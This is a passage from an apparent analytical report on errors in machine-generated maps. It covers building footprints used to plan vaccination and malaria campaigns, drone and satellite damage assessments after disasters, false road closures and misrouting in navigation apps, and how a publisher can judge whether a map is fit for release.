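Much of this error disappears if the residents-per-building figure comes from the same map. Surveyors count everyone in a few sample areas and divide by the number of outlines the map shows there. If the map has the same surplus everywhere, they will find 4.3 residents per outline instead of five, and the estimate for the district will return to about 50,000. The correction fails if the surplus varies from place to place. If the surveyors work only in towns where the map is accurate, they will find five residents per outline. In a rocky district where a third of the outlines are false, that figure would make the estimate 50% too high.

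Nigeria's polio programme plans campaigns with the country's Vaccination Tracking System. *Finding inhabited settlements and tracking vaccination progress* (Higgins, Adamu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system maps settlements and estimates their populations. A model finds buildings in satellite images and groups them into settlements, and field workers add the names. Another model then uses surveyors' counts from typical neighbourhoods to help estimate how many people of each age live in each settlement.

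Even a perfect building map contains many buildings where nobody sleeps. Planners in Zambia discard outlines smaller than 9 square metres, which are probably toilets or granaries, and those larger than 330 square metres, which are probably churches or warehouses. They still count a 20-square-metre shed as a home because its size falls between these limits.

### Choosing which settlements to visit

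Zambia's malaria programme sends teams to spray insecticide on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. Chamberlain, Pollard and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning*, reproduced the method that recent campaigns used to choose settlements:

1. Remove the outlines that are too small or too large to be homes.
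2. Group the remaining outlines into settlements, either by using existing settlement boundaries or by joining buildings within 100 metres of each other.
3. Count the outlines in each settlement.
4. Give priority to settlements with at least 25, because visiting smaller ones is inefficient.

They then applied the same rules to four building datasets. The existing boundaries came from GRID3, a project that produces geographic data for planning. Ecopia is a mapping company that licenses its African building outlines mainly for humanitarian use.

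| Dataset | Priority settlements, GRID3 boundaries | Priority settlements, grouped by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12,982 | 12,043 |
| OpenStreetMap | 20,330 | 19,202 |
| Google | 24,977 | 22,806 |
| Ecopia | 30,749 | 29,032 |

With Ecopia's data, 2.4 times as many settlements qualified as with Microsoft's. GRID3 drew its boundaries from Ecopia's outlines, which could have favoured Ecopia, but the ranking was the same without those boundaries. Of the 35,861 settlements that qualified with at least one dataset, 9,738 qualified with all four and 10,123 with just one.

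The differences were largest in the countryside. In Western province, Microsoft's data produced about a fifth as many rural priority settlements as Ecopia's. Gaps in Microsoft's coverage probably explain part of this. But Chamberlain and colleagues did not visit any settlements, so their comparison can't show how many of Ecopia's extra ones are real. Visits to a random sample of the 10,123 settlements that only one dataset supports would help estimate this.

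### A missing hamlet and a surplus shed

A surplus shed costs a team a few minutes, but an omitted hamlet of 30 houses leaves 150 people out of the plan.

A threshold can turn a small omission into a large one. Suppose the spraying campaign covers only hamlets with at least 25 mapped houses. If the model misses six of a hamlet's 30 houses, the map shows only 24, and all 30 go unsprayed.

Houses missing from the map also make a spraying campaign look more successful than it was. These campaigns commonly aim to cover 80% of eligible buildings. If the map shows 1,000 houses and the teams spray 800, they will report that they reached the target, even if the area has 1,250 houses and they covered only 64%.

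The 2016 polio outbreak in Borno, in north-east Nigeria, shows the harm that a wrong belief about where people live can do. The state reported four cases, a year after the World Health Organization had taken Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries. The virus was most closely related to one found in Borno in 2011, so it had spread undetected for about five years. Fighting with the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of much of the state. According to Higgins and colleagues, officials had assumed that too few people remained there for the virus to keep circulating.

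A visit plan can be designed to catch omitted buildings. *Comparison of Micro-Census Results for Magarya Ward* describes a 2018 census of one ward in Sokoto, also in Nigeria. Planners marked every building they could see in a satellite image, then divided the whole ward into 129 areas of 20 to 36 buildings, with boundaries that followed roads and compound walls. Each area was a day's work for one of 21 teams. A team responsible for a whole area can find houses that the image did not show, which a team given a list of buildings would have little reason to look for.

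Zambia's settlement boundaries do not offer this protection. *Developing High-Resolution Population and Settlement Data for Impactful Malaria Interventions in Zambia* explains that they come solely from building outlines and remove the need for nationwide field mapping. That saves a lot of money, but a hamlet with no outlines also has no boundary, so a planner using the finished map won't see that anyone lives there.

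### Four maps of Africa's buildings

The disagreement in Zambia is part of a wider pattern. *Building footprint data for countries in Africa* (Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues, 2024) compared the Ecopia, Google, Microsoft and OpenStreetMap data available in January 2023. Across 879 provinces and similar regions, the average number of buildings per region was 556,615 in Ecopia's data, 534,676 in Google's, 241,978 in Microsoft's and 110,616 in OpenStreetMap's. In Oromia, Ethiopia, Google's data had 14.8 million buildings and Microsoft's had 2.2 million.

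At five residents per building, those two counts imply a population of 74 million or 11 million for Oromia. No careful planner would accept either figure without a survey, but the same error in a single rural district would be much harder to notice.

The datasets match more closely in cities than in rural areas. The researchers divided the continent into cells of about 100 metres and used IoU to measure how closely each pair of datasets matched on which cells contain buildings. In Southern Africa, the median IoU between the three company datasets was 0.94 in urban centres and 0.65 in rural areas. Across the continent, the Ecopia and Google datasets matched most closely, with a national median IoU of 0.60.

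Some of the largest gaps in the building data were unrelated to how well a model recognised roofs. Microsoft's data left out Kinshasa, one of Africa's largest cities, apparently because the company had not processed images of it. Google's data had gaps in conflict areas where aid agencies work, such as North Kivu in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Cabo Delgado in Mozambique. Microsoft later published a file showing which areas it had covered. Planners need this file to distinguish areas where the model found no buildings from areas that were never processed.

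Outlines also differ in what they represent. In towns in Western Sahara, OpenStreetMap often had a single outline for a whole city block. A planner who assumed five residents per outline there would estimate five people for the entire block.

Chamberlain and colleagues had no authoritative building map to test the datasets against, so they could not rank them by accuracy. They concluded that no dataset was best everywhere and that the datasets were not interchangeable. Google and Microsoft have since released newer data, so planners should compare the current versions for their district.

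### What field teams found

After the 2016 polio cases, the programme in Borno needed to know which settlements were still inhabited. Higgins and colleagues had analysts examine satellite images of 11,927 settlements. Grass grows quickly in Borno's short rainy season, but daily use keeps paths and courtyards clear. The analysts judged 8,062 to be inhabited, 662 partly abandoned and 3,203 abandoned. They set the population of the abandoned ones to zero.

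Between May and September 2017, security personnel visited 1,631 of these settlements and reported whether anyone lived there. Their reports matched the analysts' judgments for 84.3% of the settlements. Of the 1,250 settlements that the analysts had judged at least partly inhabited, 186 (15%) were empty. Of the 381 they had judged abandoned, 70 (18%) had residents, so a plan based only on the images would have allocated no vaccine to them. Some of the mismatches may have arisen because people left or moved into a settlement between the image and the visit. Because the personnel visited places chosen for vaccination work, these error rates may not hold for the rest of the state.

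Despite these errors, the images made planning more efficient. In the first round of a vaccination campaign for places too dangerous for civilians, 64% of the settlements that teams visited were empty. In the second, planners began to favour settlements that looked inhabited, and the share fell to 32%. This large drop is encouraging, although the two rounds were not a controlled experiment. Wasted journeys are also far more serious in Borno than in a peaceful district, because each one exposes the team to attack.

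In Borno, people interpreted the images, although a model had first found most of the settlements. A trained analyst could review about 1,000 settlements a week if the images were available. At the time of publication, Higgins and colleagues were using the analysts' judgements to train a model for the same task, and that model would also learn the analysts' mistakes.

Finding buildings in an image may still leave a lot of sorting to do, as a field check in Ghana shows. *Reaching the last mile with ivermectin mass drug administration against onchocerciasis* describes a search for communities that river blindness treatment might be missing. A satellite image showed 479 possible locations, and teams visited 265 of them over nine days in March 2024. Local guides said the others were abandoned or only temporary shelters. After the teams grouped neighbouring households and added census data, they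 had 19 named, inhabited settlements.

Twelve of the 19 had no treatment registers of their own in the previous round, which hid their need for drug distributors. The search was therefore worthwhile, even though most of the 479 locations did not turn out to be separate settlements. Its weak point is the 214 locations that nobody visited, because if the guides were wrong about one of them, the people there would still be missing from the plan.

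A machine-made map with errors can still be much better than the map it replaces. Around Lake Chad, the older maps were the problem. Hand-drawn maps often left out remote hamlets, and vaccinators had missed many settlements, according to *Response to Poliovirus Outbreaks in the Lake Chad Sub-Region*. A mapping project completed by the end of 2018 added settlements missing from earlier maps.

### How a damage map works

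After a disaster, a population map needs a second layer that shows which homes people can still live in. To make it, analysts or a model usually compare images from before and after the disaster and give each building a damage class. The building outlines normally come from a map made before the disaster, because a house swept away by a flood can't be traced in later images.

Many damage maps use the Joint Damage Scale. It has four grades ("no damage", "minor damage", "major damage" and "destroyed") and a fifth class for outlines with no obvious building. Missing roof tiles count as minor damage, and a partly collapsed roof or wall counts as major.

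Robin Murphy's group at Texas A&M University built a system that grades building damage in drone images. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes its use after two hurricanes. Software joins the drone's photographs into one large image and places older building outlines, such as Microsoft's, over it. A model related to U-Net then gives every pixel a damage class, and the software adds up the pixels inside each outline to choose a class for the building. The model uses only images taken after the disaster.

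The software classes damage from the pixels inside a building's outline, so its result depends on where the outline lies. If the outline of a house 10 metres wide is 2.8 metres too far to one side, 28% of it covers the ground next to the house. For a hut 5 metres wide, the figure is 56%. If a storm leaves the hut standing but fills the yard with debris, most of the pixels in the outline show debris, and the software may class the hut as destroyed.

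A false outline can also be counted as a destroyed house, because the "destroyed" class includes buildings that are no longer there. If an outline contains only bare ground, a flood may have carried the house away, the owner may have demolished it the year before, or an earlier model may have mistaken a boulder for a house. An image from just before the disaster would show whether a house was still standing there. A house missing from the older map gets no damage class, so any damage to it goes uncounted.

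### How far the outlines shift

The 2.8-metre shift is typical. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) compared 21,619 of Microsoft's outlines with drone images from nine US disasters. The outlines were out of place by an average of 2.77 metres. The average for each disaster ranged from 1.67 metres after Hurricane Ida to 4.93 metres after Hurricane Laura. The mean IoU between the original and corrected outlines was 0.65.

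The size and direction of the outlines' shift varied within a single image, so moving them all by the same distance would not correct it. Annotators drew corrections for a third of the buildings, and software applied the nearest correction to the rest. The average shift therefore includes many estimates, although reviewers checked the result.

### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Emergency managers in Florida used the drone system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the system graded damage to 415 buildings in about 18 minutes and that people inspected all its output before delivery.

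The developers had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The model had clearly learned something useful, but its score is too low to rely on when deciding what should happen to an individual house.

The damage labels for one image, of the coastal community of Dekle Beach, depended heavily on the image's resolution and the placement of building outlines. Internet connections in the field were poor, so the drone team shrank the image before sending it, and each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres. The developers judged the resulting labels invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution image, the labels changed for 38 of the 46 buildings (82.6%). They also moved the building outlines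 into place by hand, which changed 18 labels (39.1%) compared with the unaligned outlines.

The test behind the 39.1% figure compared two sets of the model's labels with each other and did not establish which were correct, though the 2025 paper on the deployment describes the figure as a loss of performance. On the 4,092 test buildings, using unaligned outlines lowered macro F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524. Dekle Beach may have been an unusually bad case, or many of its labels may have been wrong both before and after the correction.

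Faster software would have saved little time in these hurricanes because the images typically took about a day to reach the developers, while the model graded the buildings in minutes. In one case someone carried the data to the emergency managers by hand, and the system could not run until the drone team had left the field. Sending a smaller image to save time was reasonable, but it made the damage map unusable.

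### Drone and satellite labels disagree

A model learns damage classes from examples that people have labelled, and those labels also depend on the image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels given to the same 15,814 buildings in drone and satellite images taken after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Annotators used the same building outlines and damage scale for both, and the satellite annotators did not see the drone images or their labels.

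The satellite and drone labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings. This is a minimum because, when several satellite images showed a building, the researchers counted whichever label agreed with the drone label. When they used only the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight, 32% of the labels differed. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time, so inconsistent labelling of the satellite images explains little of the disagreement with the drone labels.

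Satellite images generally showed less damage than drone images. They led to about 21% more "no damage" labels but nearly the same number of "destroyed" labels. This makes sense because the loss of a whole building is visible from almost any height, while missing roof tiles may not be. A satellite pixel in this study covered 30 to 64 centimetres, compared with 2 to 5 centimetres for a drone pixel.

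The drone labels may be wrong too, because the researchers had no ground inspections to check them against. Neither drone nor satellite images can reliably show water damage inside a house. A review committee changed 24% of the satellite labels, and reviewers corrected 5.9% of the building labels in *CRASAR-U-DROIDs*, the drone dataset used for both this comparison and the hurricane model.

This limits how much a test score can show. A model that reproduced every satellite label would still disagree with the drone labels for more than a quarter of these buildings.

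### Damage maps checked on the ground

After Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in November 2013, HOT's volunteers used satellite images to tag damaged buildings in OpenStreetMap. In the largest ground check described here, the American Red Cross and REACH, a humanitarian information initiative, then sent trained students to 1,340 of the buildings in six municipalities. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) reports that only 36% of the volunteers' damage classifications were correct.

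| Class | Share in volunteers' map | Share found by field teams |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 33% | 14% |
| Major damage | 29% | 39% |
| No or partial damage | 38% | 47% |

The volunteers' tags were right 36% of the time, compared with about 34% if they had assigned them at random in the same proportions. Marking every building as having no or partial damage, without looking at any images, would have been right 47% of the time.

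The tags often overstated or understated the damage. Of the buildings tagged as destroyed or collapsed, only 16% were destroyed, and 15% had no damage. Half of the buildings tagged as undamaged had major damage or were destroyed.

Part of the problem was how the map recorded uncertainty. Buildings without a damage tag counted as undamaged, but the volunteers were told to leave a building untagged when the image was unclear. The undamaged category therefore also covered buildings that the volunteers could not assess, and possibly buildings that nobody had checked. A machine-made damage map would have the same flaw if it showed buildings under cloud as undamaged. A separate class for buildings that the image does not show clearly would avoid this.

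The other main problem was the images. Reviewers rechecked a small sample of buildings that field teams had found badly damaged but volunteers had marked as undamaged. In most cases the damage was not visible in the image. When the interim results came out, Pierre, a member of HOT's mailing list, asked for a better analysis of what kind of imagery such work needs. Better images would help both volunteers and models. Having more volunteers vote on the same images would not reveal damage that isn't visible in them.

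The field teams' results were also imperfect. The teams started 20 days after the typhoon, 10 to 13 days later than the volunteers, and residents had repaired some houses by then. The teams also used four damage classes while the volunteers used three, so the researchers had to combine two of the four. Repairs could make a correct "destroyed" tag look wrong, but they can't explain why so many buildings tagged "undamaged" turned out to have major damage.

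Damage assessments after earthquakes have had similar results. IMPACT Initiatives cites a study of the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in which remote analysts classed 36% of buildings correctly and missed 64% of the damaged ones. Another study, of the 2010 Haiti earthquake, compared image-based assessments with field surveys using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Assessments from satellite images scored 0.22, and those from sharper aerial photographs scored 0.31. An earthquake can crack a building's walls or crush its ground floor while leaving the roof whole, and such damage is hard to see from above.

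These three checks show how little information about damage some overhead images contain, but they tested people, so they do not measure the accuracy of current models. Responders have also used models on satellite images, including after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi.

The drone and satellite comparison describes two studies that tested automated maps against ground inspections. One used 830 inspections to test only whether a model could identify damaged buildings. The model's average precision, which summarises precision across all confidence thresholds, was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers simplified the inspectors' grades. The other study found that radar-based damage estimates correlated with 172 inspections after the 2020 explosion in Beirut. Identifying damaged buildings is easier than grading the damage, and is often all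 that responders need on the first day.

### Fast maps and slow decisions

The strongest argument for making maps quickly is that responders have to act before good information exists. Six weeks after Typhoon Haiyan, the Philippine government reported 1,127,041 damaged houses, but this figure was largely an estimate based on municipal officials' first reports. Delay also makes a map less accurate. Some satellite images reached the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's volunteers more than a week after the typhoon, when people were already rebuilding. IMPACT Initiatives recommends that suppliers deliver images within 24 to 48 hours.

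The American Red Cross says in *Mapping the Effects of Typhoon Haiyan*, an interview with its mapping coordinator Robert Banick, that the Red Cross network used the volunteers' maps to measure damage and deliver aid. The maps also included roads, buildings and place names, which could help a driver even where the damage tags were wrong, so the interview is not evidence that the tags led to good decisions.

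In Florida, responders cared more about getting usable results than about accuracy. During Debby, one mapping specialist at an emergency centre was soon overloaded, and many other staff could not easily read the map files. The developers added spreadsheets and documents with street addresses. They later trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about how well the model performed. Of the 21 who completed a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no. The developers had not yet measured whether the system improved any decision.

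This lack of interest in accuracy is worrying because people can later use a damage label for a purpose that requires more accuracy. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of inspections on the ground. According to a National Academies report that Manzini and colleagues cite, people labelled some of the damage wrongly, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. The agencies then rejected remote inspections for future disasters.

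Responders can act on a damage map before anyone inspects the buildings if they can reverse the decision. A relief team that finds intact houses can drive on to the next town, so a rough map is good enough to choose its first stop. Demolishing a house or refusing its owner compensation should wait for an inspector.

Responders can even choose the wrong first stop if a map's errors differ between towns. After Haiyan, the volunteers' excess "destroyed" tags were mainly in Tacloban, the city with the most media coverage. They did not overestimate damage in Carles, which got far less attention. Using that map to compare the two places would have favoured Tacloban.

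A small ground survey can catch an error of this size before an agency divides its supplies. If a team visits 100 randomly chosen houses in a town and finds 14 destroyed, the true share is probably between 9% and 22%. That result would be enough to reject a map showing 33% destroyed. A few people could do the survey while the first trucks are on their way.

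## Map errors in navigation

A navigation service can send the drivers of those trucks the wrong way even when every road on its map is real. The service combines the road network with information about who may use each road and which roads are currently open, and an error in any of these can produce a bad route.

### The layers behind a route

A navigation service starts from the road network and its attributes, including speed limits and the vehicles each road is open to. A live layer adds current traffic, hazards and closures. The route calculation then estimates how long each stretch takes to drive and looks for the route with the lowest total:

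travel time = Σ (length / speed)

A navigation service leaves out any stretch of road that its live traffic layer shows as closed. Suppose a trip takes 12 minutes by motorway and 25 by a country lane. The service will choose the lane if the motorway is missing from the map's road network, if an attribute wrongly bars cars from it, or if the live layer shows a false closure. The driver sees the same bad route in all three cases and can't tell which error caused it.

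In a German-language post about Maps, Google says that it uses AI to analyse billions of images, along with data from local partners and users, and can therefore update the map more than 100 million times a day. That is about 1,160 updates a second, far too many for people to review. If only one in a million were wrong, the map would still gain 100 errors a day. In the same post, Google credits AI with helping to develop fuel-saving routes, so by its account machine learning contributes to route planning as well as to the map. None of this shows that a model caused any particular false closure, since closures can also come from a road authority's data or a driver's report.

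### False closures

In 2021 Google Maps and TomTom wrongly showed dozens of Oxford's roads as closed, with hardly any open route through the east of the city. According to BBC News' *Oxford Low Traffic Neighbourhoods* (2021), Oxfordshire County Council said this happened after it submitted data to a Google system about new schemes to keep through traffic out of residential areas. Some streets did have new bollards, but a bollard blocks a street at one point and leaves the houses on both sides reachable. One plausible explanation is that some software turned each barrier into the closure of a whole street. A check that accepted official data as correct would have missed the error.

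Google has said much less about larger failures. On 29 May 2025, the Ascension Day holiday, its map showed motorways across Germany as closed, many of them near Berlin, Düsseldorf and Dortmund. Drivers looking for other routes caused jams on them. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany* (2025) reports that the false closures lasted a few hours. Google told a Berlin newspaper that its data comes from other companies, public sources and users, and that it was reviewing the problem. It later described the cause only as "a technical issue", according to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*. TechSpot speculates that holiday traffic warnings or Google's new AI features played a part, but offers no evidence for either.

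A similar error lasted longer on 10 March 2026, when for more than half a day Google Maps showed the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed. Diverted drivers filled the city's streets at rush hour. In the City of Wiesbaden's statement *False Report Circulated for Hours*, Andreas Kowol, the head of the city's transport department, called for such errors to be corrected "within minutes, not hours". The statement does not give a cause.

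On the Brenner motorway in northern Italy, Google Maps directed drivers between Bolzano and Trento to exit at Egna because of a closure that did not exist. The motorway's operator told 9colonne, an Italian news agency, that the only work in progress was resurfacing, which narrowed the carriageway. The error may have come from software treating a roadworks notice as a full closure, but nobody has confirmed this.

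In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road through Perthshire in Scotland, as closed when it was open. It sent drivers down a single-lane road through villages including Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc in Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes how the lane had to carry traffic in both directions and some drivers had to reverse to get out. According to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026), residents of three villages could not leave home by car, and the disruption lasted a whole weekend. Google said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause, and users still reported trouble days later.

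When a detour along a lane fills up, a navigation app normally raises its estimated travel time and sends later drivers another way. But if the map falsely shows the main road as closed, the app won't send drivers back to it, however slow the lane gets. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the main road and 30% of their drivers follow the app, the lane gets 300 extra vehicles an hour until somebody removes the closure from the map.

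In January 2022, a stretch of the Dutch A2 motorway between Utrecht and Amsterdam disappeared from Google's suggested routes in one direction, and drivers had to use local roads. The OECD's *Google Maps AI Glitch Removes Major Highway Segment* (2022) reports that Google acknowledged the error and soon corrected it. Road maps usually store the two carriageways of a motorway as separate lines, so a broken link, a wrong attribute or a false closure on one line could explain the error. The cause is not clear from Google's acknowledgement.

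### Real roads on the wrong route

Other errors send drivers down roads they should avoid. In February 2024 two German tourists, Philipp Maier and Marcel Schoene, were driving from Cairns to Bamaga in northern Australia when Google Maps directed them onto an old dirt track through Oyala Thumotang National Park. After nearly 60 km their four-wheel drive sank into mud beneath a surface that looked dry. They had no phone reception and walked to the town of Coen, arriving a week after they got stuck, according to SBS's *German tourists were lost for a week in Queensland*.

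The track was real, and a satellite image would have confirmed it, but the route did not account for the park's closure to the public, which lasted from December 2023 to the end of June 2024 according to Popular Science's *Tourists say they got stranded in the Australian wilderness*. Google later removed the road from its map. This protects tourists, but a ranger who needs the track can no longer find it there. Marking a seasonal restriction would have served both. Google named its usual sources (other companies, images and users) but did not say which one had failed. A ranger said other visitors had been misdirected in the park before.

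Maier explained that they had followed the strange route because "maybe the main road is closed because of a high river". This was a reasonable guess, since the app often has data on closures that drivers can't see. For the same reason, an absurd detour can look like useful local knowledge. Many drivers have little to check a route against. Popular Science cites a 2022 YouGov survey in which 43% of US adults said they could not navigate without GPS.

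A Google Maps error in Utah seems to have come from the choice of destination. According to the OECD's *Google Maps glitch strands drivers on Utah's East Mountain* (2024), people who searched for "Utah" got directions to a remote dirt road. Nine incidents followed, including one in which an 18-wheel truck got stuck in mud, and some drivers needed rescuing at night. Maps usually store a single point for a whole state to position its label. If Google's software treated that point as an address, it could have calculated a correct route over correctly mapped roads to the wrong place. Google fixed the error after pressure from the sheriff's office.

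These three OECD entries, on the A2, Queensland and Utah, all attribute the error to AI. A machine wrote their summaries, and the only reason given in OECD's *Google Maps Error Strands Tourists in Australian Wilderness for a Week* is that Google Maps uses AI to generate routes. By that standard, any fault in the service would count as an AI failure, including a road closure that a council clerk entered incorrectly. The entries are useful as a list of incidents but not as evidence of their causes.

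Some errors occur simply because a map is not updated after a street changes. In Edinburgh, navigation apps sent cars and delivery vans down Greenside Lane, which had become a flight of steps. One delivery driver quoted by Fortune (2024) followed the satnav partly because they remembered using the street before it changed. The council wrote to Apple and Google.

### Collapsed bridges and legal cases

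In September 2023 the family of a man named Paxson sued Google for negligence after he died at a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. According to the lawsuit, he was driving home through an unfamiliar neighbourhood when Google Maps directed him over the bridge, which had collapsed in 2013. The edge had no barrier, and his car dropped about 6 metres.

According to the lawsuit, several people had told Google about the bridge. The suit includes emails from a resident who used the map's correction feature in September 2020 to warn that the app was sending drivers over the bridge (Fortune, 2023). The North Carolina State Patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company had dissolved. There may have been no road authority with a reason to notify Google, so reports from residents were especially important. The family also sued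 the private companies it considers responsible for the bridge and the land beside it.

In November 2024, three men died in Uttar Pradesh, India, when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river. A police officer said that floods had brought down the front part of the bridge earlier that year, according to The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead*. Police suspected that a navigation app had misled the driver. They opened a case against four public works department engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official, Deccan Herald reported.

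Fortune reported the Paxson family's claims when the family filed them, and Deccan Herald covered the start of a police case, so neither report shows whether Google was legally responsible. In both cases, the missing bridge needed a barrier on the road as well as a correction on the map, since some drivers use another app or none.

### What driving traces can correct

A driving trace is the series of positions that a phone or car sends as it moves. If traces show that vehicles keep travelling along a road marked as closed on the map, the closure is probably false. But a false closure also reduces this evidence, because drivers who follow the map avoid the road.

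The amount of traffic determines how much this matters. Suppose r vehicles an hour normally send traces along a road, and a share d of them divert. If the rest arrive independently of each other, the time needed for a 95% chance of receiving at least one trace is roughly

t = 3 / (r × (1 − d))

The table assumes that nine in ten of these drivers divert.

| Road | Normal traces | Traces during the false closure | Time for a 95% chance of one trace |
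|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1,000 an hour | 100 an hour | 2 minutes |
| Main road | 50 an hour | 5 an hour | 36 minutes |
| Village lane | 2 an hour | 1 every 5 hours | 15 hours |
| Remote track | 1 a week | 1 every 10 weeks | 30 weeks |

One trace would not justify reopening a road, since it could come from a repair truck or a car on a parallel road. But a motorway with these figures would produce 20 traces in about 12 minutes, so it seems unlikely that diversions left the A3 with too few traces for half a day. More probably, Google's system gave the closure more weight than the traces, or did not compare the two. Caution is reasonable because a service that reopened roads too readily could send drivers into an accident scene. A service could address this by having a person review any closure on a major road that still has steady traffic.

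Traces can also reveal that a mapped road is no longer passable, because they stop. If a road normally produces 50 traces a day, a whole day without one is a strong warning. If it normally produces one a month, software would have to wait three months for three expected traces to go missing, and a tourist could arrive in that time.

On remote tracks, the few available traces can mislead. The tourists in Queensland drove nearly 60 km into the park before they got stuck. If their phones had later uploaded those positions, a program that counted vehicles on each stretch would have recorded one more use of the track. It could detect the failure only if it also checked whether the vehicle came out at the other end.

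A trace also shows only that somebody drove along a road, not that they were allowed to. AlgorithmWatch's *In Berlin, Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers* found both services routing cars through streets reserved for bicycles. It cites a 2017 study of one such street, where 97 of 100 car drivers were breaking the law. Traces from those drivers would have wrongly indicated that the street was open to cars, and the apps may have sent some of them there.

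A single source can also produce many traces. In February 2020 a German artist used 99 phones to make Google Maps show a traffic jam, an episode deCourville recalls in the article on Scotland.

### What user reports can correct

Drivers can report things that a trace doesn't show, such as why a road is blocked. Google Maps lets people mark crashes, objects on the road and construction, then asks other users to confirm them. McNeal (2026) explains in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* that a report normally expires if nobody confirms it. In October 2026 this process failed in some areas, apparently including Chicago, and old reports stayed on the map for hours or days.

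Expiry works well on busy roads, where somebody can confirm or reject a report within minutes. It is hard to choose a suitable time limit for quiet roads. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a lane that one app user drives each day. If reports expire after three hours, the warning will probably vanish before that person arrives, even though the tree is still there. If reports last a week, a false one will divert drivers for a week, and none of them will reach the spot to reject it.

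Permanent changes need a different kind of report, and somebody has to know where to send it. In November 2022, a person used a public website run by National Highways, which manages England's main roads, to report that Google's and Apple's maps still showed a northbound slip road that no longer existed (*Google maps and apple maps showing wrong info*, 2022). The person said that heavy vehicles were making dangerous U-turns as a result. Eighteen days later, an anonymous update told the person to contact Google and marked the report as "Fixed", although this referral had not corrected either map.

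Fixing a reported map error may correct only one instance of a wider problem. After AlgorithmWatch published its findings, Google stopped routing cars through the cycle streets named in the article but still routed them through others in Germany. If a rule for converting road data had caused the error, correcting that rule would have fixed all the affected streets. A report about one street should therefore prompt a search for others with the same tags or from the same source.

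Google also receives wrong or malicious reports, so it can't apply every one, but it can rank them by the harm they describe. Even a single report of a collapsed bridge should lead to a prompt check of a recent image, a call to the road's owner or a temporary warning. Ignoring a true report can lead to a death, which is far worse than sending drivers on an unnecessary detour. Waiting for more users to confirm a report is a poor policy on a road that few people use.

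### Maps for automated vehicles

Some automated vehicles use much more detailed maps, often called HD maps, which record individual lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. A one-metre error hardly matters when an app tells a person to turn left, but it can put an automated car in the wrong lane. Unlike a phone, these vehicles can check the map against the road using cameras and often laser scanners.

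The comparison starts with a rough position from satellites and wheel movement. Software then looks for nearby mapped objects, such as lane lines and signs, and adjusts the estimated position until the map and the sensor data fit as closely as possible. Objects that still don't fit are possible changes. A mapped sign that the camera can't see may be gone, and a sign that the camera sees but the map lacks may be new, so the check can find omissions as well as false features.

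Errors that affect everything in view are harder to find. If a road crew repaints all the lane lines half a metre to the left, the software may place the car half a metre too far right. Kerbs, poles and buildings can reveal the mistake, but a desert road may have few of them. The software also needs to first interpret the sensor data without the map. Otherwise, if a lane line on the map is missing from the road, it may mistake a crack or a tyre mark for that line.

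A single mismatch is weak evidence, because a lorry may be hiding the sign. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 has been removed since the last survey, that cameras miss 10% of the signs that are still there, and that they wrongly report a removed sign as present 1% of the time. After k vehicles in a row fail to see the sign, the odds that it is gone are

odds = (1 / 999) × (0.99 / 0.10)ᵏ

After one failure to detect a sign, the probability that it is gone is only 1%. It rises to 9% after two failures, 49% after three and 91% after four. A fleet can confirm a change on a busy street within minutes, but on a mountain road the next vehicle may not pass for days. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If a branch has grown over the sign, every car will miss it, and the fleet will delete it from the map with high confidence even though it still applies.

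Liu and colleagues found that OpenStreetMap's lane tags usually failed to give the correct layout, so lane data needs this kind of checking. But that test and the rule-based test on German lane maps both used stored data, so neither measures how reliably a moving vehicle would detect a change.

A vehicle also has to act before the rest of the fleet can confirm what it detected. If the map shows a stop sign and the camera does not, the safe response is to stop, which delays the vehicle by a few seconds. If the camera detects a sign that the map lacks, the vehicle should obey the sign. The dangerous case is a new stop sign hidden behind a parked lorry, because neither the old map nor the camera will show it.

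## Deciding whether a map is fit to release

No set of checks will find every error in a map, so a publisher has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable for the map's intended use. *Aeronautical Information Management* (2018), which sets out procedures for flight data from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, defines verification as confirming that data meet their specification and validation as confirming that they meet the requirements of "a specific intended use". This meaning of validation is narrower than the usual one in mapping. A building layer can have the precision its makers promised and still be unfit for a vaccination team, which needs high recall, meaning few missing buildings.

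### Use, worst error and evidence

To decide whether to release a map, the publisher first specifies what it will be used for. The publisher then identifies the most harmful mistake the map could plausibly contain and looks for evidence that such mistakes are rare enough.

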